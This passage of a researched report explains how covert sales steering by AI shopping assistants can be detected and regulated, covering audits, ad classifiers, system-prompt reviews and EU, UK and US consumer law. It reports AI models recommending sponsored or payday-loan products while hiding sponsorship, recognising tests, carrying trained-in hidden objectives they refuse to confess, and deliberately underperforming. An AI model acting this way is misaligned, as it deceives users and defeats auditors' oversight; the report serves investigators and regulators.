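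Suppose an assistant targets the 2 percent of users who are easiest to persuade, as a model learned to do in one of the training experiments, and recommends buying to them 60 percent of the time instead of 10. Across all users, the rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent, and detecting that increase would take nearly 15,000 conversations per arm. An investigator who successfully imitated the targeted users would need only about a dozen. Test accounts with different histories are therefore worth building, including some whose past conversations mention debts or plans to save.

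The assistant may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models picked out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. These results measure the ability to recognize tests and don't show that models behave better when they notice one. A deployer could also use ordinary software to spot bursts of similar requests from new accounts and give those requests a harmless system prompt.

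The best defence is to make tests look like normal use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues kept the original spelling of the questions, sent the questions through household internet connections, and usually left about two hours between repeats.

### Asking for a comparison table

Ordinary users can't run thousands of conversations, but they can change how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' flight test on ten open models and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, then added one of four short instructions to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

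| Added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. It worked least well on IBM's granite-4.0-micro, which still made them 8 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer reduced the rate from 45 to 26 percent, a smaller effect than the user's request had.

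It is less clear how much the table itself contributed. The most successful instruction also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone achieved most of the reduction, and Maier and colleagues did not test a table without it. Someone who cares about more than price would have to tell the assistant what else to compare.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. When users in financial distress asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, the open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers argue that someone in that position can't shop around, so only safety training would help, although they didn't test the table on these requests. A table of payday lenders would probably do little good, but one that also listed total repayments and alternatives, such as asking the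 landlord for more time, might help.

A table also helps users who lack information more than users who are impatient. In the running example, seeing the full later cost stops a patient user from buying, but a user with a β of 0.7 buys anyway. That user would benefit more from asking for the table today and deciding tomorrow.

Investigators can test for steering by asking for a recommendation with and without a table, in separate conversations, and checking whether the assistant stops recommending a more expensive product when asked for the table. An effect as large as the one Maier and colleagues found would show up in a few dozen conversations. Both requests should ask for the cheapest acceptable product, because a change in the user's priorities would be a legitimate reason for the assistant to change its answer.

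### Looking for advertising in transcripts

An investigator who has real conversations, perhaps donated by users, can search them with classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort text into categories. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on AI search tools' answers, including some with an advertisement that a language model had worked into the text. When they tested the classifiers on new advertisements, the hardest to detect were subtle ones that newer models had written using factual arguments.

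| Classifier | Share found, ads like those in training | Share found, subtle factual ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word or part of a word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, a small language model | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, based on which words appear | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Changing the style of the ads hardly affected the best classifier, but it could let a deployer evade the simpler ones. This is a problem for ad blockers, which should ideally be small enough to run on a user's device.

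If covert advertisements were rare, many of even the best classifier's warnings would be wrong. The published results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2 percent of the answers without advertisements. If 1 percent of all answers contained one, about 82 percent of its warnings would be correct, but if only 0.1 percent did, about 31 percent would be. One source of such errors, according to *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), is that ordinary answers from YouChat and Microsoft Copilot already contained some advertising language, especially where they reused text from a brand's website.

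These classifiers look for passages that promote something. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots also steered people by making the unsponsored books sound dull, and those descriptions contain no promotion to find. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare how the assistant describes sponsored and unsponsored products across many conversations.

### Sales tactics and dark patterns

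In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (2025), Deol, Contro and Brandão tested whether software can recognize a sales conversation. They had a language model write 630 conversations between chatbots and users of different ages. In a third of them the user asked for a recommendation, in a third the chatbot offered one unprompted, and in the rest it recommended nothing. GPT-4 sorted 86.4 percent of the conversations correctly after seeing one example of each kind, but only 65.4 percent without examples. A much smaller model, which could run on a user's device, sorted 78.6 percent correctly.

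One error in every seven conversations is too many for automatic penalties, but classifiers this accurate may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read. Real conversations could be harder to classify than simulated ones. The categories also only partly match covert steering, because a user may ask for a recommendation and get a secretly sponsored one, and an unprompted suggestion can be honest and useful. The classifiers also didn't have to identify pressure, which some of the chatbots used as a sales tactic.

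Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, can also miss covert steering. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of dark pattern in 14 models. Other models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48 percent of them on average, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The categories include favouring the developer's own products and fostering a false sense of friendship, but none covers false urgency or pressure to spend. The researchers also could not systematically test commercial chatbots with their private system prompts, so a good score is weak evidence of what a particular deployer has done with a model.

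All these rates depend on how the replies are judged. When Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies, the share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 percent, depending on the judge. In an early version of their test, the judge could also read the assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it counted them as disclosed. The measured rate of concealment was 3 percent, instead of the roughly 96 percent that Wu and colleagues had reported. Investigators should show the judge only what the user saw and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

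### Reading and logging system prompts

The system prompt is the most direct evidence of what a deployer wanted. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined prompts from 88 AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or published prompts. A language model proposed labels, trained reviewers checked them, and an instruction counted as problematic only if three experts agreed. Thirty-four of the products (38.6 percent) had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, although nearly all had protective instructions too.

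This doesn't show how common covert selling is, because the collection includes general chatbots, coding assistants, agents and search tools, and public collections may not be representative. The most common problems concerned user control and manipulation, but these were often instructions for agents and coding assistants to act without asking for confirmation. The experts classed one instruction that could help a company keep subscribers, "Never end or suggest ending the conversation," as borderline.

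Reviewers may also overlook the instructions that matter most for present bias. Lin and colleagues' guidelines exclude instructions essential to a product's function. A rule to send dinner suggestions at 6 p.m. could look like a basic feature of a food-ordering assistant, even if the company chose that hour because users' plans to cook tend to fail then.

A prompt is an imperfect guide to a model's behaviour. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about whether prompts reliably control a model. Companies can also change a prompt at short notice, and a reply may reflect instructions from several companies that can't see one another's prompts.

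A single published prompt is less useful than a dated log of every version, along with the model and product data in use at the time. An investigator could use the log to rerun the same conversations with and without a suspicious sentence and see what the sentence does. They could also compare immediate purchases with delayed ones to see whether the sentence has more effect when the purchase is immediate. But this method can miss steering that the deployer has trained into the model, because the logged prompts may then contain nothing suspicious.

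### Auditing a model for hidden aims

Researchers test how well investigators can uncover trained-in behaviour by planting it in a model and asking someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in one such exercise, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025. In another exercise that year, run by Taylor and colleagues, teams with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

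AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model using various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
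|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its system prompt | 35.5% |
| Also read the most suspicious of many automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Also have another model write openings for its replies | 51.6% |
| Also have it write users' messages, with another model preparing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Also have it continue plain text that another model had prepared | 58.0% |
| Also alter its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

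More access did not always help. Some tools produced false leads for the investigator, and the altered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. Tools that examine or change a model's internals worked best on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but the best text-based tools worked better even there.

Investigators' success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Across all tools, they succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 percent of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. A deployer that fine-tunes an assistant on sales conversations also trains it on examples, but may have no reason to train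 it against confessing.

None of the 14 behaviours involved hurrying people into purchases. Some related ones, including flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, appeared in ordinary replies, and the investigator reliably found them just by chatting. A general habit of urging people to buy now would probably be about as easy to find. Pressure applied only to certain users would be harder to detect. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the investigator rarely discovered it in conversation. When the investigator could make the model write users' messages, some of these said the user worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. A model trained to pressure people who are trying to save might be detectable the same way. A shop's chat window doesn't offer this access,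 so the deployer or model provider would have to cooperate.

### Following what customers do next

Refunds, cancellations and complaints can reveal harm even when nobody can explain how the assistant caused it. The best way to measure that harm is to randomly assign users to the suspect assistant or to a version without the suspect instruction or training, then follow both groups for several months. The deployer already has the necessary records, and a regulator may be able to demand them.

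Investigators should compare refunds per user, not just per purchase, because an assistant that pushes harder also changes who buys. If half of the regretted purchases in the earlier made-up example were returned, 6 percent of the shoppers told to "buy today" would get refunds, compared with 1.1 percent of those told to compare first. A test with about 220 shoppers per group could detect that difference. Comparing refunds per purchase takes longer because, if 5 percent of conversations end in a sale, collecting 680 purchases takes 13,600 conversations per group.

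Outsiders can observe some outcomes without the company's help. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online shops. Among people who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to the product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in how assistants affect shopping. Their measure can show which assistants people follow, but it can't distinguish good advice from steering, because people visit products that suit them as well as ones an assistant has pushed.

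Complaints probably understate covert steering, since people who don't notice it, like most users of Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbots, have nothing to report.

Refunds are a weak measure of present bias because the purchases it affects most, such as takeaway meals and films, are often impossible to return. A high refund rate may therefore point to misleading descriptions or poor products instead of impatience. A better measure would be to ask a random sample of users what they plan to spend that month, then count how often users of each version of the assistant make purchases that break their plans. If the suspect version causes more broken plans only when the product is available immediately, impatience is the most likely explanation.

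## Consumer law against false urgency and subscription traps

A company that sells through an AI assistant must follow the same consumer law as one that sells through a web page. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), said this on November 24, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain. Under most of this law, the test is whether a seller deceived or pressured a typical customer. It rarely matters whether the customer broke their own plan, so the law covers some ways of exploiting present bias but not others.

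### When a sales practice is unfair

The main European Union law on selling to consumers is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it both falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence roughly means the care and good faith that customers can expect from a trader.

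According to a summary by EU Monitor, the directive's more specific rules treat misleading and aggressive practices as unfair if they lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are banned in all circumstances, so a regulator that relies on it doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's decision.

The law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful, which makes the test hard to apply to present bias. In *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors*, a High Court judgment on British rules derived from the directive, Mr Justice Richards (2026) noted that the rules protect people who take reasonable care of themselves, not "over-hasty" ones. But in a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition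 leaves room for cognitive biases to impair a person's decisions, although British courts don't have to follow that ruling.

A regulator could also avoid the average-consumer test. When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the directive's test concerns the average member of that group. If an assistant pressed only users who had said they were trying to stop spending, the regulator could argue that those users were the group. The directive also protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity. EU Monitor's summary uses "naivety" for credulity, in the sense of gullibility rather than a failure to foresee one's own present bias.

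Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 kept most of these tests but made them much easier to enforce. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company broke the law without going to court. In a notice about the retailer Marks Electrical, the CMA gives the maximum fine as 10 percent of a company's global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. Breaking a formal promise to the regulator can cost another 5 percent of turnover.

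In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair, even if the seller says nothing false, when it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

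### False deadlines

The seventh item on the EU blacklist bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision and deprive people of the time to make an informed choice. Britain has the same ban. The ban probably covers a timer that restarts with the same offer, like many of those Mathur and colleagues found, and an assistant that invents a deadline in conversation.

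The best-documented British case concerns Emma Sleep, an online mattress seller. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating it in November 2022 and went to court in October 2024. In May 2026, the CMA announced that Emma had admitted using misleading countdown timers, false "high demand" messages and misleading discount claims (CMA, 2026). The High Court approved a settlement on May 22, in which Emma promised, among other things, not to advertise a limited-time sale if a very similar deal would continue afterwards. Bristows' *Wakeup call for Emma Sleep* adds that Emma must give the CMA data on the timers it showed from June to November 2026, and has five days to fix any breach it suspects. Emma paid no fine because the case began under the CMA's old powers.

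The CMA was less successful with Emma's "was £1,000, now £500" prices. It wanted the court to require at least one sale at the higher price for every two at the lower one. Emma admitted that some of these comparisons were misleading, but on July 30 Richards refused to impose the ratio. He reasoned that a higher price could be realistic if Emma genuinely believed it could sell many mattresses at that price, even if few people paid it. He left the terms of any other order to a later hearing.

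Emma also argued that its misleading prices had not harmed consumers collectively, because most customers were happy with their mattresses. Richards rejected this because the misleading claims had affected people's decisions, and satisfied customers might have been less satisfied if they had known they were misled. A regulator therefore doesn't need evidence that customers regret their purchases, which is useful when an assistant's users never find out that it steered them.

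The case is nevertheless about deception rather than present bias. Richards found that Emma's typical customer could wait for a good deal, and that Emma used urgency messages to stop people waiting. Many apparently did wait. Between September 2023 and February 2024, Emma offered its Hybrid mattress at full price 93 percent of the time, but made less than 4 percent of the mattress's sales at that price. People also benefit from a mattress over years, so the desire for immediate enjoyment probably explains few of these purchases.

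More recent cases have gone faster. Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) reports that on October 14 the CMA fined Wayfair £4.8 million for advertising a "24-hour flash sale" on products that stayed at the same price or got cheaper afterwards. The CMA also fined Appliances Direct £1.2 million for similar banners, whose discount codes kept reappearing for days. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), an update by the CMA's head of consumer protection, says both investigations began in November 2025. They took eleven months, compared with three and a half years for the case about Emma's timers.

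The fines were still far below the maximum. Wayfair's fine was about 0.05 percent of its worldwide revenue, which is roughly $12 billion a year. If a company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine must be more than ten times what the false deadline earns to deter it. The public figures don't show how much either company earned from its banners.

### Manipulative design on platforms

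The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader rule that can apply even without a false claim. Article 25, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The German digital industry association BVDW (2025) calls this the EU's first concrete ban on dark patterns for platforms.

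The rule has two large gaps. First, it covers only online platforms that publish material other people supply, such as marketplaces and social networks. An assistant that sells only its own shop's products would normally fall outside it. Second, it doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. The directive covers nearly all selling to consumers, so it usually governs false timers even on marketplaces.

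It is therefore hard to say what Article 25 adds for shoppers. Jakubek's thesis, *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture* (2026), is about the unclear boundaries between these laws. Enforcement also seems weak, because the DSA Observatory's *Investigation* concludes that platforms still use manipulative design despite the ban.

### Leaving a subscription

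The largest American case on subscriptions concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme. The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to leave. According to the FTC's complaint, cancelling online involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for about 35 million customers. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

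Only part of this case could involve present bias. A long cancellation process gives members a reason to put off cancelling, but someone whom a company enrols without consent hasn't given in to temptation.

The FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on online subscriptions. It requires sellers to disclose the terms before they take payment details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In October 2024, the FTC adopted a more detailed "click to cancel" rule, which would have required clear terms, express consent and simple cancellation. The rule never fully took effect. According to Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and an appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

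The court objected to the FTC's procedure, not to easier cancellation. Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports that the FTC had not done a required preliminary analysis of the rule. The decision restored a 1973 rule that, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, covers only prenotification plans. In these plans, the seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as some book clubs do. Most streaming and software subscriptions don't work this way.

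On March 11, 2026, the FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking by asking for public comments, due April 13, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). The FTC did not propose a draft rule and asked whether one was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). The FTC continued to bring cases under Section 5 and ROSCA, and roughly 30 states had their own measures, as Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reported in May. Even without the federal rule, an American company that obstructs cancellation therefore takes a legal risk.

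Britain will have a more detailed law from January 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues* (2026) lists its main requirements as clearer information before sign-up, regular reminders before renewals and a straightforward way to cancel. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract as one sign of an aggressive practice, but doesn't specify how many cancellation steps are too many.

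The earlier cancellation example suggests how easy leaving has to be. If cancelling takes effort e and each month of delay costs c, a naive subscriber keeps postponing when:

e > βc / (1 − β)

With a β of 0.7 and a monthly loss of 3, the subscriber postpones cancelling indefinitely if the effort of cancelling exceeds 7. If the monthly loss is only 1, that threshold falls to about 2.3. Cheap subscriptions therefore need the easiest cancellation, although a regulator might worry more about expensive ones.

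Reminders can help subscribers who haven't noticed an unwanted subscription, but not those who have noticed it and keep putting off cancelling. In Einav and colleagues' inattention model, subscribers have an average 18 percent chance each month of noticing an unwanted subscription. At that rate, a subscriber would take 5.6 months on average to notice. A reminder in the sixth month that everyone read and acted on would reduce the average to 3.9 months.

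The evidence that easier cancellation changes behaviour is mostly indirect. Einav and colleagues found that more subscribers left when their payment cards expired, which suggests that many people leave if doing nothing ends the subscription. A right to cancel easily is weaker because the customer still has to act. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that gym members were slow to leave even though a short note was enough to cancel. Ending subscriptions unless customers renew them would probably help more than making cancellation easier, but it would also cut off people who wanted to continue and forgot to renew.

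The UK government's *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living* estimates that people in Britain spend £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions and save an average of £14 a month by cancelling one. These figures imply about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6 percent of the 155 million in the country. They indicate how large the problem may be, but nobody yet knows how many of these subscriptions people will cancel under the new rules.

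### Fourteen days to change your mind

A cooling-off period lets people undo a decision after the temptation has passed, whether or not the seller lied. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives people who buy online 14 days to withdraw from most contracts, and British law provides a similar right. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide an electronic withdrawal function. The FTC's three-day cooling-off rule mainly covers sales at people's homes and temporary locations and doesn't apply to purchases made entirely online.

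The European right of withdrawal has exceptions for many of the purchases that best fit the β model. Buyers can't return food that spoils quickly, such as a takeaway. If they agreed to it beforehand, they also lose the right to withdraw from buying a game or other digital product once the download starts.

Britain's new rules will add a 14-day cooling-off period after a free trial becomes a paid subscription or a long contract renews. This should help much more with annual contracts than with monthly ones. In the cancellation example, even a naive subscriber cancelled when waiting meant paying for another twelve months, but kept putting it off when waiting meant paying for only one more, so they would let the cooling-off period on a monthly contract pass.

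People return things they bought in a hurry, at least when returning them is practical. In the field study of low-stock messages, the extra sales brought many more returns. But a right to return can also encourage purchases. Emma lets customers try a mattress for 200 nights and considers this guarantee a reason people buy. A naive buyer may accept an offer because they are sure they'll return the product if they regret it, then keep putting off the return. A longer return period doesn't solve this, since it also gives them more time to procrastinate.

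Making people wait before the purchase takes effect would avoid that problem, because doing nothing would cancel the sale instead of completing it. But it would also delay every purchase that people were right to make, which is hard to justify for a film but easier for a large loan.

### Checks and warnings before credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, extended credit law to most buy now, pay later plans. The previous directive left out many instalment plans because it excluded loans below €200 and interest-free loans. Under the new rules, which apply from November 20, 2026, lenders must assess whether a customer can repay, and advertisements must warn that borrowing costs money. Borrowers have 14 days to withdraw from the agreement.

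These rules don't apply when a seller lets customers pay up to 50 days after delivery, charges no interest and involves no outside lender. For large online sellers, the limit is 14 days. Britain has also legislated to regulate buy now, pay later lending from July 15, 2026. In May 2025, by contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had treated many of these lenders like credit card companies.

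A credit check protects people who can't afford to repay, but present-biased borrowers can often afford to. The naive borrower in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model repays everything, including the penalty for delay, so a lender that checked only income would approve the loan. A law would have to limit that penalty, or require the lender to tell borrowers what similar customers usually end up paying, to protect this borrower.

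General warnings may not help much either, since a present-biased borrower may already know the full cost. Aliaev and Kiss tested a reminder, and Bogliacino and colleagues tested a confirmation page. Both had little measurable effect, though neither was a warning about borrowing.

Limits on repeat borrowing look more promising. In Allcott and colleagues' model of payday loans, banning the loans harms borrowers, while limiting how often they can renew them may help by getting them to repay sooner, as they had wanted to. This is a prediction from a model fitted to experimental data, not a measured effect of a law. It fits the wider theory because a limit on renewals acts as a real deadline for repayment.

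### A true deadline that exploits impatience

Suppose the user who told a budgeting assistant that they had given up games is tired one evening. At ten o'clock, the assistant offers them a game at half price until midnight. The price really does double at midnight, and the offer doesn't return.

In the running example, the game offers 10 units of enjoyment tonight against a later cost that feels like 8.4 to someone with a β of 0.7, so the user buys it. By the next evening, they would be less tired and the enjoyment would be only 8. The half-price game would then be worth 8 − 8.4 = −0.4, and they would refuse it. The deadline removes the chance to decide after a night's sleep, which would have protected a user who hesitated, without making the game more attractive.

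| Rule | Needs something false or misleading? | Would it cover this offer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK bans on false deadlines | Yes | No |
| EU and UK rules on misleading practices | Yes, which can include leaving out key facts | Only if the assistant hid something important |
| EU and UK rules on aggressive practices | No | Possibly, if the company put undue pressure on the user |
| EU and UK professional diligence tests | No | Possibly |
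| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | Probably not, because other law covers the sale |
| FTC Act, deception | Yes | No |
| FTC Act, unfairness | No | Possibly |
| European 14-day right to withdraw | No | Usually not after the download starts |
| Credit checks | No | Only if the user borrows and can't afford to repay |

The professional diligence test looks like the best route in Europe. It is hard to say a company is acting in good faith when it knows about a user's plan and times its offer for the moment they are most likely to break it. But the regulator would also have to show that the offer distorted behaviour, and the company could reply that an average consumer would have declined. The regulator would then need to show that the company aimed the offer at people trying to save, perhaps using its message logs or a timing test.

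The FTC would face a similar argument. One unwanted game is a small loss, but small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. The company would say that the user could reasonably have avoided the loss by saying no, and the FTC would have to answer that the company chose to make the offer when refusing was hardest. If the assistant hadn't known about the user's plan and had sent everyone the same offer, both regulators would have a much weaker case.

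The settled cases provide little guidance on true urgency claims, because Emma, Wayfair and Appliances Direct all made false ones. Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) interprets the Emma order as separating legitimate promotional pressure from unlawful manipulation. A true midnight deadline looks legitimate by that standard, unless the company's method of choosing which users see it counts as manipulation.

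### Enforcement or new rules

Industry groups such as CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, argue that governments should enforce existing consumer law instead of adding new laws such as the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. This argument is largely convincing for false deadlines. The EU banned them in 2005, long before Mathur and colleagues found 157 deceptive timers. A second ban would add little, whereas the CMA issued fines within a year of gaining new powers.

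Weak enforcement can also put companies that comply at a disadvantage. After Emma Sleep changed its promotions in January 2025 in response to the investigation, it estimated that its net revenue for the quarter fell by 40 to 60 percent, and it blamed competitors that continued as before. Richards did not have the evidence to decide whether the changes caused the fall or whether competitors gained from it. But Emma's request for the same rules across the sector is reasonable, since shoppers can easily move to a rival that still advertises bigger discounts.

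The argument is weaker where a law is vague, because a more specific rule can make enforcement easier even if the conduct is already illegal. Emma settled the dispute about its timers, but the one about its reference prices went to trial and depended on what an average consumer would think of them. The British government says the current law makes such cases difficult, so it is now considering adding fake "was" prices and invented discounts to the list of practices that are always unfair.

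Better enforcement also can't stop legal practices, such as offering a tempted user a genuine discount that ends at midnight. A ban on all short deadlines would cover this but also prohibit ordinary one-day sales, which help people who had already planned to buy. A narrower rule could apply only when a user has told the company about a plan to limit their spending and the company uses that information to sell to them. The regulator would have to prove what the company knew and how it used the information, but wouldn't have to decide how patient an average consumer should be.

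## Laws and proposals aimed at AI assistants

Consumer law covers an assistant because a company uses it to sell things, but a few newer rules apply specifically because the company uses AI. The most important one in force is the EU's AI Act, which has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2, 2025. The European Commission wants to go further with the Digital Fairness Act, which it proposed on November 11, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change or reject the proposal.

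### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. A regulator has to show that the system used such a technique, and that its aim or effect was to appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The regulator must also show that this decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

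The Commission explained how it interprets these conditions in its 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which don't bind the courts. It describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. An assistant that waits until a user is tired before making an offer seems to fit this description, since present bias is a cognitive bias and tiredness is part of the user's situation. The guidelines also cover systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example because human raters rewarded manipulation during training. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its system prompt doesn't tell the assistant to manipulate users. But an assistant that makes the same plain offer to everyone at any hour probably uses no manipulative technique, even if impatient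 people accept it more often.

It is harder to show that an offer impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. A user who sees the true price and deadline has the relevant information. In the β model, present bias changes how much weight they give to the later cost, not what they know about it. The Commission excludes lawful persuasion, and the AI Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with the law. A regulator could reply that making a decision includes being able to keep to one's own plan, and that the guidelines treat manipulation as an attack on people's autonomy. The wording allows both readings.

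Nudging an ordinary impatient adult toward an ordinary purchase would rarely break Article 5(1)(a), mainly because the ban requires significant harm. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One unwanted €40 game clearly falls short. But harm can accumulate, according to the preamble, and someone who gives in every week spends €2,080 a year, which could be serious for a person in debt. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add up small losses across many users, though it is unclear whether a court would accept this.

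### Whether impatience counts as a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique.

Present bias is not on that list. Under the guidelines, a specific social or economic situation includes extreme poverty and may include temporary problems such as unemployment or excessive debt. Loneliness doesn't normally qualify, because anyone can be lonely. Most people may have some present bias, so the same reasoning would exclude it. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble. This example resembles the payday loans in Wu and colleagues'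 tests.

A present-biased user who is deep in debt might therefore have protection, but only because of the debt. An equally present-biased user with a good salary would not, even if the assistant used the same trick on both.

The AI Act also has transparency rules, which Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) lists among the main changes of the third quarter of 2026. Chatbots must let people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Users don't learn from this notice who is paying for a recommendation or what the deployer has asked the assistant to do.

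### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Commission says in the notes accompanying its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that it has kept the substance of the directive and added rules for digital markets. A breach of any of these rules would automatically count as unfair, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

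Article 10 would forbid companies from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Much of its wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface, so it would cover a shop's own assistant, which normally falls outside that Act. Companies might still dispute whether a sentence the model writes in a conversation is part of the interface's design.

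The proposal also bans ten specific designs in all circumstances. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) describes three of them, and *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes three more. The examples in the right-hand column below illustrate how an assistant might use these designs and are not part of the proposal.

| Banned design | Possible equivalent in a conversation |
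|---|---|
| Creating an impression of scarcity | Hinting that a product will soon sell out |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Asking whether the user really wants to waste money by declining |
| Making the highlighted option look like the only one | Offering instalments as if the shop took no other payment |
| Fake notifications | Messaging the user about an event that never happened |
| Repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Answering every "no" with a new argument |
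| Deliberately complicated refusal | Asking five questions before cancelling a subscription |

The ban on repeated attempts could make a large difference. In the earlier example, prompting someone five times instead of once raised the chance that they give in from 10 to 41 percent. Under this ban, the shop could ask only once.

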